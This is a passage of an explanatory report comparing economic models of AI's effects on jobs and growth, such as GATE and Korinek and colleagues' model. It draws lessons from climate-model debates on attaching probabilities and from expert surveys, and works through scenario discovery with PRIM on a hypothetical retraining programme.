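In GATE, an imaginary planner who runs the world economy makes nearly all the decisions. The planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise a typical household's benefit from consumption over time. No companies compete, nobody hesitates to try a new tool, and AI takes over a task as soon as it can do it and the benefits exceed the costs. The planner's patience and dislike of risk are inputs, but no input represents the gradual spread of AI use.

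This has a large effect on the results. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), describes spending 10% of world output on computing as a 50-fold increase, which puts actual spending at about 0.2%.

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, tried to make the planner more realistic. They had it count only a tenth of the benefit of research spending, as a company might if rivals copied its ideas, and the model's investment in 2025 barely changed. They then added a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and the model's investment fell to about 15% of output. Actual investment was still far lower, and they could not determine why.

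The GATE paper takes the mismatch partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, though it accepts that investors may see faults in the model. The second explanation seems more likely, because investment is the main behaviour that GATE calculates rather than assumes, and its first-year figure is wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

In GATE, the user chooses what happens to displaced workers, because the model does not calculate it. Either all of them move at once to tasks that AI cannot do, which is the default, or none of them ever works again. This choice between extremes affects growth as well as jobs, because workers who move relieve the bottlenecks.

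Suppose AI has taken over 30% of tasks and digital workers are so plentiful that these tasks no longer limit output. With the default elasticity, GATE's equations multiply the economy's total labour input by 2.5 if all displaced workers move to other tasks and by 1.7 if none do. If labour's share of income is 0.6 and nothing else changes, output rises by 72% in the first case and 39% in the second. The ratio between the two labour inputs is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of tasks AI has taken over, so it grows from 1.4 at 30% to 10 at 90%.

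### What the Anthropic Institute model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues model job losses in more detail than GATE does, and they list what their model omits.

One effect the model omits is falling demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can cost other people their jobs. Suppose, as an invented example, that every 100 job losses cause another 30. Those 30 cause 9 more, and so on, for a total of about 143. A programme based on the model would then be too small by almost a third.

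The model also leaves out robotics, so work outside the cognitive occupations is safe from AI until 2030, and displaced office workers can look for jobs there. In the extreme scenario, pay in these other occupations rises to 34% above what it would be without AI. Robots that could do some of this work would reduce both the pay and the number of jobs available to displaced workers. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason.

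AI has very little effect on research in the model. Research gets the same share of GDP with or without AI, so AI helps it only by making the economy richer. Even in the extreme scenario, where GDP is a third larger, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030. Research also doesn't improve AI in the model, so modellers have to account for AI that helps to build better AI by adjusting the gain per use, *a*, by hand. If a modeller raises *a* from 0.45 to 0.80 because they believe AI will improve itself, a sensitivity analysis will show uncertainty about self-improvement as uncertainty about the gain per use.

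In the model, workers who change occupation also earn the full wage of their new one immediately. But studies of displaced workers find that they lose 10 to 20% of their pay when they are re-employed, and that the losses fall mainly on those who switch occupation. This omission is smaller, but it matters to a ministry that pays income support.

### Comparing the two models

In the extreme scenario, US GDP is growing by 15.4% a year by 2030. With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% as early as 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The two models' results are much closer if we compare them at similar levels of automation instead of on the same date.

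| Model and setting | Share of tasks AI has taken over | Annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, US | 27% | 15.4% |
| GATE, default, world | 30% | Over 20% |
| GATE, default, world | 50–70% | Over 30% |
| GATE with cautious investors and workers who cannot move, world | 40% | 12% |

The models produce similar growth for a given amount of automation and differ mostly in how soon the automation arrives. In mid-2027, AI has taken over about 4% of tasks in the extreme scenario and roughly 30% in GATE. Korinek and colleagues assume a gradual adoption path, while GATE's planner invests enormous sums and uses the results at once. Varying GATE's inputs could not have shown that slow adoption matters, because GATE has no input for adoption speed.

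The two models' rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, at 0.5 and about 0.6. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1, and with a value above 1, the tasks that AI cannot do would hold back growth much less. The models are also not fully independent, since Epoch AI thanks Anton Korinek and Chad Jones, two of the Anthropic Institute model's five authors, for feedback on GATE.

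### Six climate models with the same inputs

Climate economists made a much larger comparison in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018). They gave six models the same uncertainty about three inputs: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity, which is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The models included GCAM, which other researchers later used to project AI's electricity use, and Nordhaus's DICE.

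Each team ran its model 125 times, once for every combination of five values of each input. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted a simple quadratic formula to each model's results and ran the formula, instead of the model, on a million random sets of inputs. This shortcut makes global sensitivity analysis possible for slow simulations. When they checked it against a million runs of one full model, the averages were off by about 0.3% and the standard deviations by 1.2%, except for economic damage, where the standard deviation was off by 44%.

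The models' median estimates of warming by 2100 ran from 3.6 to 4.2 °C. Results varied much more within each model, where the middle 80% spanned a range roughly 1.9 to 2.7 °C wide, depending on the model. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the inputs mattered more than differences between the models.

The climate result depends partly on how the models were compared. They represent technology so differently that they could not share a common technology input, so each team adjusted its own settings until output per person varied by the agreed amount. This removed most of the disagreement about what makes economies grow, which is the main issue in models of AI. The climate result therefore doesn't show that a ministry could choose any respectable model of AI and concentrate on its inputs.

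The comparison also left out uncertainty about the damage from warming, because only three of the six models included damage. Although the models gave similar temperatures, those three produced very different estimates of the social cost of carbon, the total harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. FUND, which assumes much lower damage, gave figures about a tenth of those from DICE and WITCH.

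Climate modellers had also compared and vetted their baselines for years, which probably brought the baselines closer together. Researchers have done much less of this for models of AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models of AI progress, with little independent checking. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, adds that economists' detailed labour-market models are often sensitive to their assumptions and that few researchers have applied them to AI.

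The climate result therefore probably does not apply to AI models yet. It may apply to a narrow question, such as how much output rises for a given amount of automation, but not to when the automation arrives or how many people lose their jobs.

### A procedure for the ministry

The ministry can start by listing the mechanisms that each candidate model omits and the likely effect of each omission.

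| Mechanism | GATE | Korinek and colleagues | Likely effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Left out | Assumed path | Change comes too early |
| New tasks for people | Left out | Assumed ratio | Too many job losses |
| Time needed to find a new job | All or nothing | Calculated | Unemployment far too low or too high |
| Falling demand after job losses | Left out | Left out | Too few job losses |
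| Need for robots in physical work | Left out: AI can do any task without them | Left out: AI does no physical work | Too much automation in GATE, too little in the other model |
| Research that improves AI | Through spending on research | Only through the assumed gain per use | Change comes too slowly |

It is best to make this list before seeing any results. Potlogea and Ho point out that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks to make a model's results less extreme may be forcing it to give a desired answer.

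The next step is to run at least two model structures on the same inputs. The table below does this for the ministry's country of 10 million workers, using three rules for what happens to displaced workers. It shows how many more people are out of work at the start of 2030 than would be without AI.

| Inputs | All move at once (GATE's default) | Search takes time (Korinek and colleagues) | None ever works again (GATE's alternative) |
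|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Substantial | 0 | 80,000 | 900,000 |
| Extreme | 0 | 810,000 | 2,700,000 |

The middle column is based on the unemployment rates that Korinek and colleagues report. The right-hand column is based on the share of tasks that AI automates (*m* × *d* × ψ) and leaves out new tasks because GATE has none. Changing the inputs within the middle column moves the result from 10,000 to 810,000. Keeping the substantial inputs and changing only the rule moves it from 0 to 900,000, so the rule matters about as much as the inputs.

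GATE's two rules are deliberate extremes, and a ministry should not plan for either. A better second structure would be the search model with falling demand added. If every 100 losses led to 30 more (an invented figure), the substantial scenario would give about 114,000 people instead of 80,000.

The ministry should also test the models against past data that the modellers did not use to set them up. For example, unemployed people in Korinek and colleagues' model find jobs at a rate of 23% a month in normal times, against 22% in US data, but this match does not test the model because they set its quit rate from the same data. The ministry could test it by entering the manufacturing jobs that the United States lost to Chinese imports and checking whether the model reproduces how long the workers stayed unemployed. The *GATE* paper notes that studies of such shocks usually find large obstacles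 to workers moving between industries, occupations and regions, which is evidence against GATE's default rule.

GATE is harder to test because it has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* (2025) lists calibration with real-world data as further work. The model's documentation warns that the program can fail to find the right solution for some inputs, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether an odd result persists. Anyone running thousands of random combinations of inputs should do the same.

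*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) raises a deeper objection to testing models on past data. If AI changes what firms and workers do, equations that fitted the old economy may not fit the new one. Passing such a test is therefore less reassuring, but a model that cannot explain how workers coped with earlier shocks is still a poor choice for studying the next one.

Finally, the ministry should report the structural gap separately from the range due to inputs. For the substantial scenario, it could say that the search model gives 80,000 people and that adding an assumed fall in demand raises this to 114,000. Across the three sets of inputs, the search model alone gives 10,000 to 810,000. More measurement of adoption would narrow the range due to inputs but not the structural gap. Narrowing that gap would require evidence on how spending and hiring respond when many people lose their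 jobs at once.

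## Deciding whether to attach probabilities

The ministry's search model gives between 10,000 and 810,000 extra people out of work in 2030, depending on the scenario. Officials who have to fix a budget will want to know how likely each scenario is. Suppose one of them gives the modest scenario an 80% chance, the substantial one 18% and the extreme one 2%. Labour loses 1%, 6.75% and 27% of its tasks in these scenarios, so the average loss is

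0.80 × 1% + 0.18 × 6.75% + 0.02 × 27% ≈ 2.6%

A colleague who prefers 60%, 30% and 10% gets an average of 5.3%, twice the first official's. Half of the 5.3% comes from the extreme scenario. Both officials think the modest scenario is the most likely and the extreme one the least likely, and nobody could prove either of them wrong with today's data. The extreme scenario causes most of the difference between their averages. If the first official moves eight percentage points from the modest scenario to the extreme one, the average rises to 4.6%. The gap is wider for the number of extra people out of work, which averages 39,000 with the first official's weights and 111,000 with the colleague's.

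Climate economists have argued for decades about whether to publish probabilities this fragile.

### Pindyck's case against climate models

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, asked in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) what integrated assessment models tell us about climate policy and answered "very little". His main target was estimates of the social cost of carbon, which ranged from about $10 to more than $200 a tonne of carbon dioxide.

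Most of that gap comes from the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. Economists often calculate it as

*R* = δ + η*g*

Here δ is how much less a loss counts just because it happens later, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and η is how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of climate economics, set δ close to 0 and η at 1. William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2% with Stern's values and 5.5% with Nordhaus's. Damage of $1,000 occurring 100 years from now counts as $138 today at the first rate and about $5 at the second. Measurement can't settle which values to use, because the choice depends partly on what people think they owe their descendants.

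Pindyck also attacked the equations for economic damage. In Nordhaus's DICE model, warming of *T* degrees multiplies GDP by

1 / (1 + π₁*T* + π₂*T*²)

Pindyck points out that no theory or data supports this form, and that modellers choose π₁ and π₂ so that a few degrees of warming cost a few per cent of GDP, which matches common opinion. Some justify the choice by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, but the IPCC took its figures from a survey of the same kind of model.

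The form of the equation has little effect on the estimated loss from mild warming but a large effect on the loss from severe warming. If 2 °C of warming costs 2% of GDP and π₁ is left out, the loss at 6 °C is 16% when damage depends on the square of the temperature increase and 36% when it depends on the cube. Pindyck thinks the possibility of very large losses is the main reason for a strict climate policy, so the models are least reliable for the losses that matter most to policy.

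Many modellers respond to such doubts with Monte Carlo simulation. As in global sensitivity analysis, they sample each uncertain input from a probability distribution, but they report the spread of results as probabilities instead of using it to rank the inputs. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) argues that we learn nothing from putting arbitrary distributions into an arbitrary equation. In one of Pindyck's tests, three distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

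Pindyck's alternative in the 2015 paper still uses probabilities, but asks experts for rough estimates of the chance of catastrophe, for example a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is then 7.5% of GDP, and it would be 10% if the experts doubled the chance of the worst case. This method is therefore also sensitive to small changes in the probability of an extreme outcome, but it has the advantage that anyone can see the guesses.

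### What carries over to models of AI

The objection to Monte Carlo simulation applies to the ministry's formula for lost tasks, *m* × *d* × ψ × (1 − ρ). In every case in the table, each input ranges from its value in the modest scenario to its value in the extreme one. The cases differ only in their assumptions about how the inputs vary within those ranges.

| Assumption about the inputs | Average share of tasks lost | Chance of losing more than 20% |
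|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, independent | 5.9% | Under 0.5% |
| Uniform (all values equally likely), independent | 7.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Log-uniform, all rising and falling together | 7.9% | 9% |
| Uniform, all rising and falling together | 9.5% | 13% |

Across the rows of the table, the average varies by a factor of 1.6, which a ministry could tolerate. But the chance of a very large loss ranges from almost zero to about one in eight, depending mainly on whether the inputs move together. Independence is a poor assumption here, as it was for the productivity formula, but nobody knows how strongly the inputs are linked. A report that gave only one row would make the chance of a very large loss look far better known than it is.

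The complaint about damage equations also applies here. Korinek and colleagues' model depends heavily on how easily one kind of work can replace another. The published estimates of this come from economies that automated slowly, whereas in the extreme scenario AI takes over 27% of all tasks by 2030.

Feedback makes small uncertainties large in both fields. In a simple climate model that Pindyck discusses, warming is λ₀/(1 − *f*), where λ₀ is the warming without feedback and *f* is the strength of the feedback. Job losses that cause further job losses follow the same formula. If every 100 losses lead directly to 30 more, as assumed earlier, an initial 100 losses become 143 in total. The total is 250 if every 100 lead to 60 more, and 500 if they lead to 80 more.

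The discount rate matters much less for AI projections that end in 2030. A payment of $1,000 four years from now is worth $924 today at 2% and $807 at 5.5%, a small gap compared with the others in these models. The rate matters more in GATE, where the planner's patience affects investment, and in any study of risks to later generations.

The inputs to models of AI's effects are also easier to check than those to climate models. Nobody will observe an economy at 5 °C of warming for decades, if ever. Korinek and colleagues point out that people can measure the share of tasks AI can do, the share of firms using it and the time displaced workers need to find jobs, and that these data will show which scenario is happening. Someone who publishes probabilities for AI adoption in 2028 can therefore check them that year. The main limitation is that almost all of the divergence between the three scenarios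 comes after 2027.

### Decisions need some kind of weighting

Metcalf and Stock (2017) reply in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* that governments need a number, and that leaving one out amounts to using zero. In 2006 the US agency that regulates fuel economy declined to put a value on reducing carbon dioxide emissions because the estimates varied so widely. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that this was arbitrary, since the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of $14 for damage worldwide and $0 for damage to the United States alone, which shows that requiring a number does not guarantee a good one.

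The same problem arises for retraining. Suppose a place costs $10,000 to prepare, whether or not anyone uses it, and is worth $40,000 if a displaced worker needs it. An extra place is then worth preparing if the chance that someone will need it is above 25%. The ministry needs the first 10,000 places in every scenario, the next 70,000 only in the substantial and extreme scenarios, and the rest only in the extreme one. If it prepares only 10,000 places and refuses to discuss probabilities, it is acting as if the chance of substantial or extreme change were below 25%.

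The 25% break-even value also shows which disagreements matter. The first official's weights imply a 20% chance of needing more than 10,000 places and the colleague's imply 40%, so they should choose programmes of 10,000 and 80,000 places respectively. They also disagree about whether the extreme scenario has a 2% or a 10% chance, which accounts for most of the gap between their averages, but both figures are too low to justify places beyond 80,000. The officials therefore don't need to settle that disagreement and can concentrate on whether change will be at least substantial. If the harm per person would be much greater when hundreds of thousands of people go without help, the break-even value would change and the extreme scenario would matter again.

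Metcalf and Stock also defend models because outsiders can inspect and rerun them. They doubt that a panel of experts could produce a transparent estimate, especially if it could not use integrated assessment models. Pindyck's 2015 proposal lets experts consult models, but the rest of the objection holds, since a panel can agree on a figure without anyone being able to trace how it reached that figure. Metcalf and Stock add that governments tend to balance such panels by viewpoint, which allows politics to influence the estimate.

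Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, argues that much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in scientific knowledge rather than from how the models are built. If so, much of it would remain without the models. This is a good defence of building them, but their results could still look more certain than they are, as Pindyck complains.

The US government compromised in its estimate of the social cost of carbon by attaching probabilities to climate sensitivity, a physical quantity, but not to the discount rate. A working group of several departments ran three models with five economic scenarios and 10,000 random draws of climate sensitivity, which makes 150,000 runs for each discount rate. It gave every model and scenario the same weight, and reported the results for each discount rate separately so that readers could apply their own values.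 For emissions in 2020, the 2016 update gave $12 a tonne at a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. The group's weakest choice was the equal weighting, which is also a judgement. As Metcalf and Stock note, it implies that all the models are equally credible even though their results differ strikingly.

### The emissions scenarios of 2000

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presents 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century and deliberately assigns none of them a probability. It explains that some of the uncertainty comes from what the modellers have left out, which nobody can quantify.

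The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. The rest of the argument, as the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises it, is that if experts give no probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own without the techniques that experts use to control bias.

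Two months later, two of the scenarios' creators, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. In their view, natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated measurements, but a century of political, economic and technical choices happens only once.

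Schneider was right about what readers would do. Within weeks, other climate researchers published probabilities of future warming that treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely, though the scenarios' creators had never said they were.

Grubler and Nakicenovic's argument is too strong if it means that human choices can never have useful probabilities. Elections and wars also happen only once, but some people forecast them consistently better than others. The "superforecasters" in Karger and colleagues' survey got that name mostly by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament about world politics. Their record supports using probabilities for events a year or so away. It is much weaker evidence for forecasts about 2050 or 2100, when the institutions may have changed.

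The argument against attaching probabilities is much stronger when the person using the forecast makes the choice. A ministry deciding whether to tax automation should calculate the results with and without the tax, rather than put a 30% probability on its own decision.

In 2026, Korinek and colleagues made the same choice as the IPCC. They say that their three scenarios are not predictions and are meant to make the consequences of different assumptions comparable. This is reasonable for a paper that many people will use for different purposes. They also report that the median answers in their survey of US adults lead to results close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures only what the public expects, but readers could easily conclude from it that this scenario is the most likely.

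### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect probabilities from people who know a subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI's economic effects, by Karger and colleagues, is a good example of the procedure and its problems.

The organisers first define questions precisely enough that someone could later check the answers. Karger and colleagues, for example, asked for forecasts of average annual US GDP growth over the five years to 2030. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by what AI could do. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, while in the rapid one it surpasses all freelance software engineers.

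Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, paid $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours, and received complete answers from 147, or 3%. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting their answers by experience and continent changed the results little. But it could not correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on such a survey and people of the same age and continent who were not.

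Next, the organisers ask for quantiles. An expert's 10th percentile is the value they think the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, and their 90th is the value they think it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The median economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth were 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0% overall, and 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5% if AI progress is rapid. Three quantiles are easier to give than a whole distribution, but they provide almost no information about the most extreme tenth of outcomes on either side.

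Each economist's answers must also be consistent with one another. The scenario probabilities must add up to 100%, and the overall forecast must fall within the range of the forecasts for the separate scenarios. Karger and colleagues contacted people whose answers failed these checks and let them revise. Even so, 11 to 21% of economists' answers gave impossible results after the researchers fitted curves to them.

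Suppose an economist gives an 80% chance that overall growth will be between 2% and 3%. The economist also gives a 10% chance of rapid progress, with an 80% range of 1% to 6% in that case. A normal curve fitted to the overall range has a variance of 0.15. The curve for rapid progress has a variance of 3.8, a tenth of which is 0.38. The other scenarios would need a negative variance to bring the total down to 0.15, which is impossible. The economist has not made a mistake, though, because the wide outcomes under rapid progress can mostly lie in the tails outside the overall range, where the normal curve assigns too little probability.

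Karger and colleagues say that either the economists' beliefs or the fitted curves could be at fault, so the 11 to 21% does not simply measure how confused economists are. Leaving these answers out may also have removed many economists who think rapid progress is likely or its effects are very uncertain, which would make the remaining group look too sure.

### Calibration and pooling

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If they give quantiles, the true value should fall between their 10th and 90th percentiles in 80% of cases. It often falls outside that range more than 20% of the time, because experts tend to underestimate uncertainty. Some organisers include test questions whose answers they know and give more weight to experts who do well on them. Karger and colleagues instead recruited superforecasters, who gave rapid AI progress an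 average probability of 12.6%, close to the economists' 14.0%. Nobody can check calibration on the 2030 questions until 2030.

Finally, the organisers combine the answers, and their method affects the result. They can take the median of the experts' 10th percentiles, then of the 50th and the 90th, or they can average the probabilities the experts give to each outcome, which creates a pooled distribution. If one expert expects growth of 1 to 3% and another 4 to 6%, taking medians gives about 2.5 to 4.5%, centred on a rate that both consider unlikely. Pooling gives about 1.3 to 5.7% and preserves the disagreement.

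| Economists' forecasts of US GDP growth to 2030 | 10th to 90th percentile, combining percentiles | 10th to 90th percentile, pooling distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.0–4.0% | 0.7–4.6% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1.2–5.5% | 1.2–6.4% |

Karger and colleagues use the median percentiles for their main results because earlier research suggests that they may be more accurate. Pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a distribution that is not itself calibrated. A ministry that wants a single forecast should therefore prefer the median percentiles, while one that must prepare for either group of experts being right should also look at the pooled distribution. It should check how the organisers treated extreme answers, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions, although some AI experts expected much more.

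The economists' average probabilities in the survey, 38.6% for slow AI progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid, do not apply directly to the ministry's own three scenarios. Using them as weights would give an average loss of 7.4% of tasks, well above both officials' results. Karger and colleagues' scenarios describe only what AI can do, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation or integration problems could delay its use, whereas the ministry's extreme scenario also assumes 60% diffusion and no new tasks for people. Economists expect unemployment of 6% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 11.9% in the extreme scenario. Most of them would probably give the extreme scenario a much lower probability than 14%.

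Survey probabilities also go out of date. Karger and colleagues collected theirs between October 2025 and February 2026, and a separate expert panel in February 2026 already rated rapid progress as more likely.

### When to give probabilities

Full probability distributions make sense when people measure a quantity regularly and few experts dispute the equations that use it. The ministry could give one for the share of firms that will use AI next year, or for how long laid-off workers normally take to find a job. It would learn within a year or two whether its ranges were too narrow.

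Rough weights are better for scenarios several years away when a budget depends on them. The ministry should publish at least two defensible sets of weights, say who chose them and when, and show the result for each scenario separately. It should also give the break-even probability, which was 25% in the retraining example, because experts who cannot agree on a probability can often agree on whether it is above or below that figure. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between using probabilities to state a fact about the world, such as that high climate sensitivity is less likely than low, and using them to summarise what would have to be true for one policy to beat another.

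A ministry should not attach probabilities to its own future decisions or to value judgements such as the discount rate. It should also avoid them when experts disagree about the equations themselves, as they do about whether AI will speed up its own development, because a single distribution would hide the most important disagreement. Smith and Stern (2011) accept that nobody can calculate which policy has the best expected result without usable probabilities, but argue that governments can still manage the risks.

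Lempert and colleagues suggest a way to use the thousands of runs from a Monte Carlo simulation without turning them into a probability curve. The analyst separates the runs in which a policy works from those in which it fails, then looks for what the failures have in common. This takes more computing, and the results depend on which policies and input ranges the analyst tests. The method is most useful when the government has affordable ways to protect itself against several different futures. If it has none, or if the science already sets clear limits on what could happen, ordinary probabilities are simpler and probably more helpful.

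## Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

Scenario discovery is the search for what a policy's failures have in common. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed it in the early 2000s, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). It starts with one policy and hundreds or thousands of model runs and works back to the conditions that make the policy fail, whereas a conventional scenario exercise starts with a few imagined futures and works out how a policy would do in each.

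### A retraining programme in 81 futures

The analyst first chooses a policy and decides what counts as failure. Suppose the ministry plans a retraining programme that can handle a loss of up to 5% of labour's tasks, which is the work of 500,000 people in its country of 10 million workers. The programme fails in any future where labour loses more than that.

Next, the analyst runs the model on many widely varied combinations of inputs. The ministry can use the simple formula for lost tasks, *m* × *d* × ψ × (1 − ρ), with the three values that Korinek and colleagues published for each of the four inputs. This gives 81 combinations, of which three are the published scenarios and 78 mix them, for example by pairing very capable AI with slow adoption. With ten inputs, the same grid would need 59,049 runs, so analysts with larger models usually draw a random sample spread evenly over the ranges.

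The programme fails in 45 of the 81 cases. In two others, labour loses exactly 5% of its tasks, which counts as a success. A computer may round these ties either way, so they are worth checking by hand. Each cell of the table below gives the number of failures among the nine combinations of automation share and reinstatement ratio.

| | Diffusion 20% | Diffusion 40% | Diffusion 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
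| **Affected share 20%** | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Affected share 30%** | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| **Affected share 50%** | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The analyst then looks for a few simple conditions that describe most of the failures. Analysts call a set of such conditions a box, because on a graph with two inputs as its axes it marks out a rectangle. Two numbers measure how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

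density = failures inside the box / all cases inside the box

The programme fails in 40 of the 54 cases where diffusion is 40% or more, which are the last two columns of the table. This condition alone captures 40 of the 45 failures, a coverage of 89%, and its density is 40/54, or 74%. Adding the condition that the affected share is 30% or more leaves 36 cases, of which 31 are failures. Coverage falls to 69% and density rises to 86%.

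The smaller box gives fewer false alarms but misses 14 failures, compared with 5 for the larger box. If expanding the programme unnecessarily would cost the ministry little, it should prefer high coverage. If expansion means building colleges that might stand empty, density matters more.

### Peeling and pasting

A person can find a good box by eye when there are four inputs, but with twenty, analysts use an algorithm, most often the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* as a way to find regions of a data set where some quantity is unusually high. It is also used outside policy. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) applied it to clinical data to find groups of patients with unusual outcomes.

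PRIM starts with a box that contains every case. It tries cutting a thin slice off either end of each input's range and makes the cut that raises density most. It repeats this step, called peeling, until the box reaches a minimum size. Then it tries putting thin slices back, which is called pasting, and keeps any that improve the box. Pasting can undo an early cut that later cuts have made unnecessary.

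The method is "patient" because each slice is small. With slices of 10%, it takes about 28 cuts to shrink a sample to a twentieth of its size, whereas an algorithm that halves the data each time needs four or five. A poor early cut therefore affects the result less. The main alternative, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), splits the data in two, then splits each part again, choosing the split that looks best at each step.

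In the ministry's example, each slice is one of an input's three values. Cutting the 27 cases with 20% diffusion removes only 5 failures, so density rises from 56% to 74%. Cutting the least disruptive value of any other input would remove 9 failures and raise density only to 67%. PRIM therefore cuts the cases with 20% diffusion first and continues as follows.

| Conditions in the box | Cases | Failures | Coverage | Density |
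|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 45 | 100% | 56% |
| Diffusion at least 40% | 54 | 40 | 89% | 74% |
| … and affected share at least 30% | 36 | 31 | 69% | 86% |
| … and automation share at least 75% | 24 | 23 | 51% | 96% |
| … and reinstatement ratio at most 0.25 | 16 | 16 | 36% | 100% |

Pasting changes nothing here, because every slice that PRIM could put back onto the last box contains at least one success.

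The algorithm produces the whole sequence of boxes, and the analyst chooses one. More conditions make a box harder to explain, and ter Horst and colleagues repeat the advice to use no more than three or four boxes with two or three conditions each. Users may not want boxes that simple, however. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which users preferred more accurate scenarios, which usually have more conditions.

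The analyst can run PRIM again on the cases outside the first box. Five failures occur at 20% diffusion, and four of them fit a second box in which AI can help with half of all tasks, at least 75% of its use is automation, and people gain at most one new task for every four they lose. All four cases in this box are failures. So slow adoption does not prevent failure if AI is very capable, mostly replaces workers and creates little new work. Together, the two boxes contain 44 of the 45 failures.

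### Testing the box on new cases

A box always fits the cases that produced it, so the analyst should test it on others. Putting each input halfway between neighbouring published values gives 16 new combinations, with diffusion of 30% or 50%. The programme fails in 11 of them. In these new cases, the condition "diffusion of 40% or more" has a density of 88%, but its coverage falls from 89% to 64% because the programme also fails in four of the eight cases at 30% diffusion.

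The edge fell at 40% because the grid had no values between 20% and 40%. If the ministry lowers it to 30% and counts all 97 cases, coverage is 91% and density 73%. The level of diffusion at which the programme fails depends on the other inputs. It is about 30% when they are at their substantial values and about 11% at their extreme values. At their modest values, the programme would not fail even if people used AI on every suitable occasion.

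Testing on new cases takes more runs, which is a problem for slow simulations. *REDS* (2019) handles this much as the climate economists did, using a statistical model that imitates the simulation to label many more cases for PRIM. On average, this method needed 75% fewer simulation runs to find boxes of similar quality.

### Counts of cases are not probabilities

The programme fails in 56% of the cases, but that does not mean it has a 56% chance of failing. The 56% figure weights all three values of each input equally, and no official has proposed equal weights. The first official in the previous section gave the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios chances of 80%, 18% and 2%. The table below applies these weights in two ways. The first applies them to each input separately. The second applies them to all four inputs together, so that only the three published scenarios can happen.

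| Weights on the 81 cases | Chance that the programme fails | Chance of failure if diffusion is at least 40% |
|---|---|---|
| All cases equal | 56% | 74% |
| First official's weights, inputs independent | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| First official's weights, inputs rising and falling together | 20% | 100% |

The formula, the threshold and the 45 failures are the same in every row. Density therefore describes the cases the analyst chose to run, not the probability that the programme will fail once diffusion reaches 40%.

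A box is useful even without probabilities because officials only have to agree on whether diffusion is likely to pass a certain level, not on the chance of each of 81 futures. Anyone can apply their own probability to diffusion passing that level.

### An energy standard, a water plan and an insurance law

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published a scenario discovery analysis of a proposed US requirement to get a quarter of the country's electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The model had nine uncertain inputs, and the requirement was especially expensive in 89 of the 882 runs. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for this kind of analysis, repeats the work with their data.

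Without intervention, PRIM kept peeling until it reached a box of 45 runs, all expensive. The box had six conditions and covered only 51% of the expensive runs. The guide follows Bryant and Lempert in going back to an earlier box with four conditions. That box contains 87 runs, of which 67 are expensive, a density of 77%. It covers 75% of all the expensive runs.

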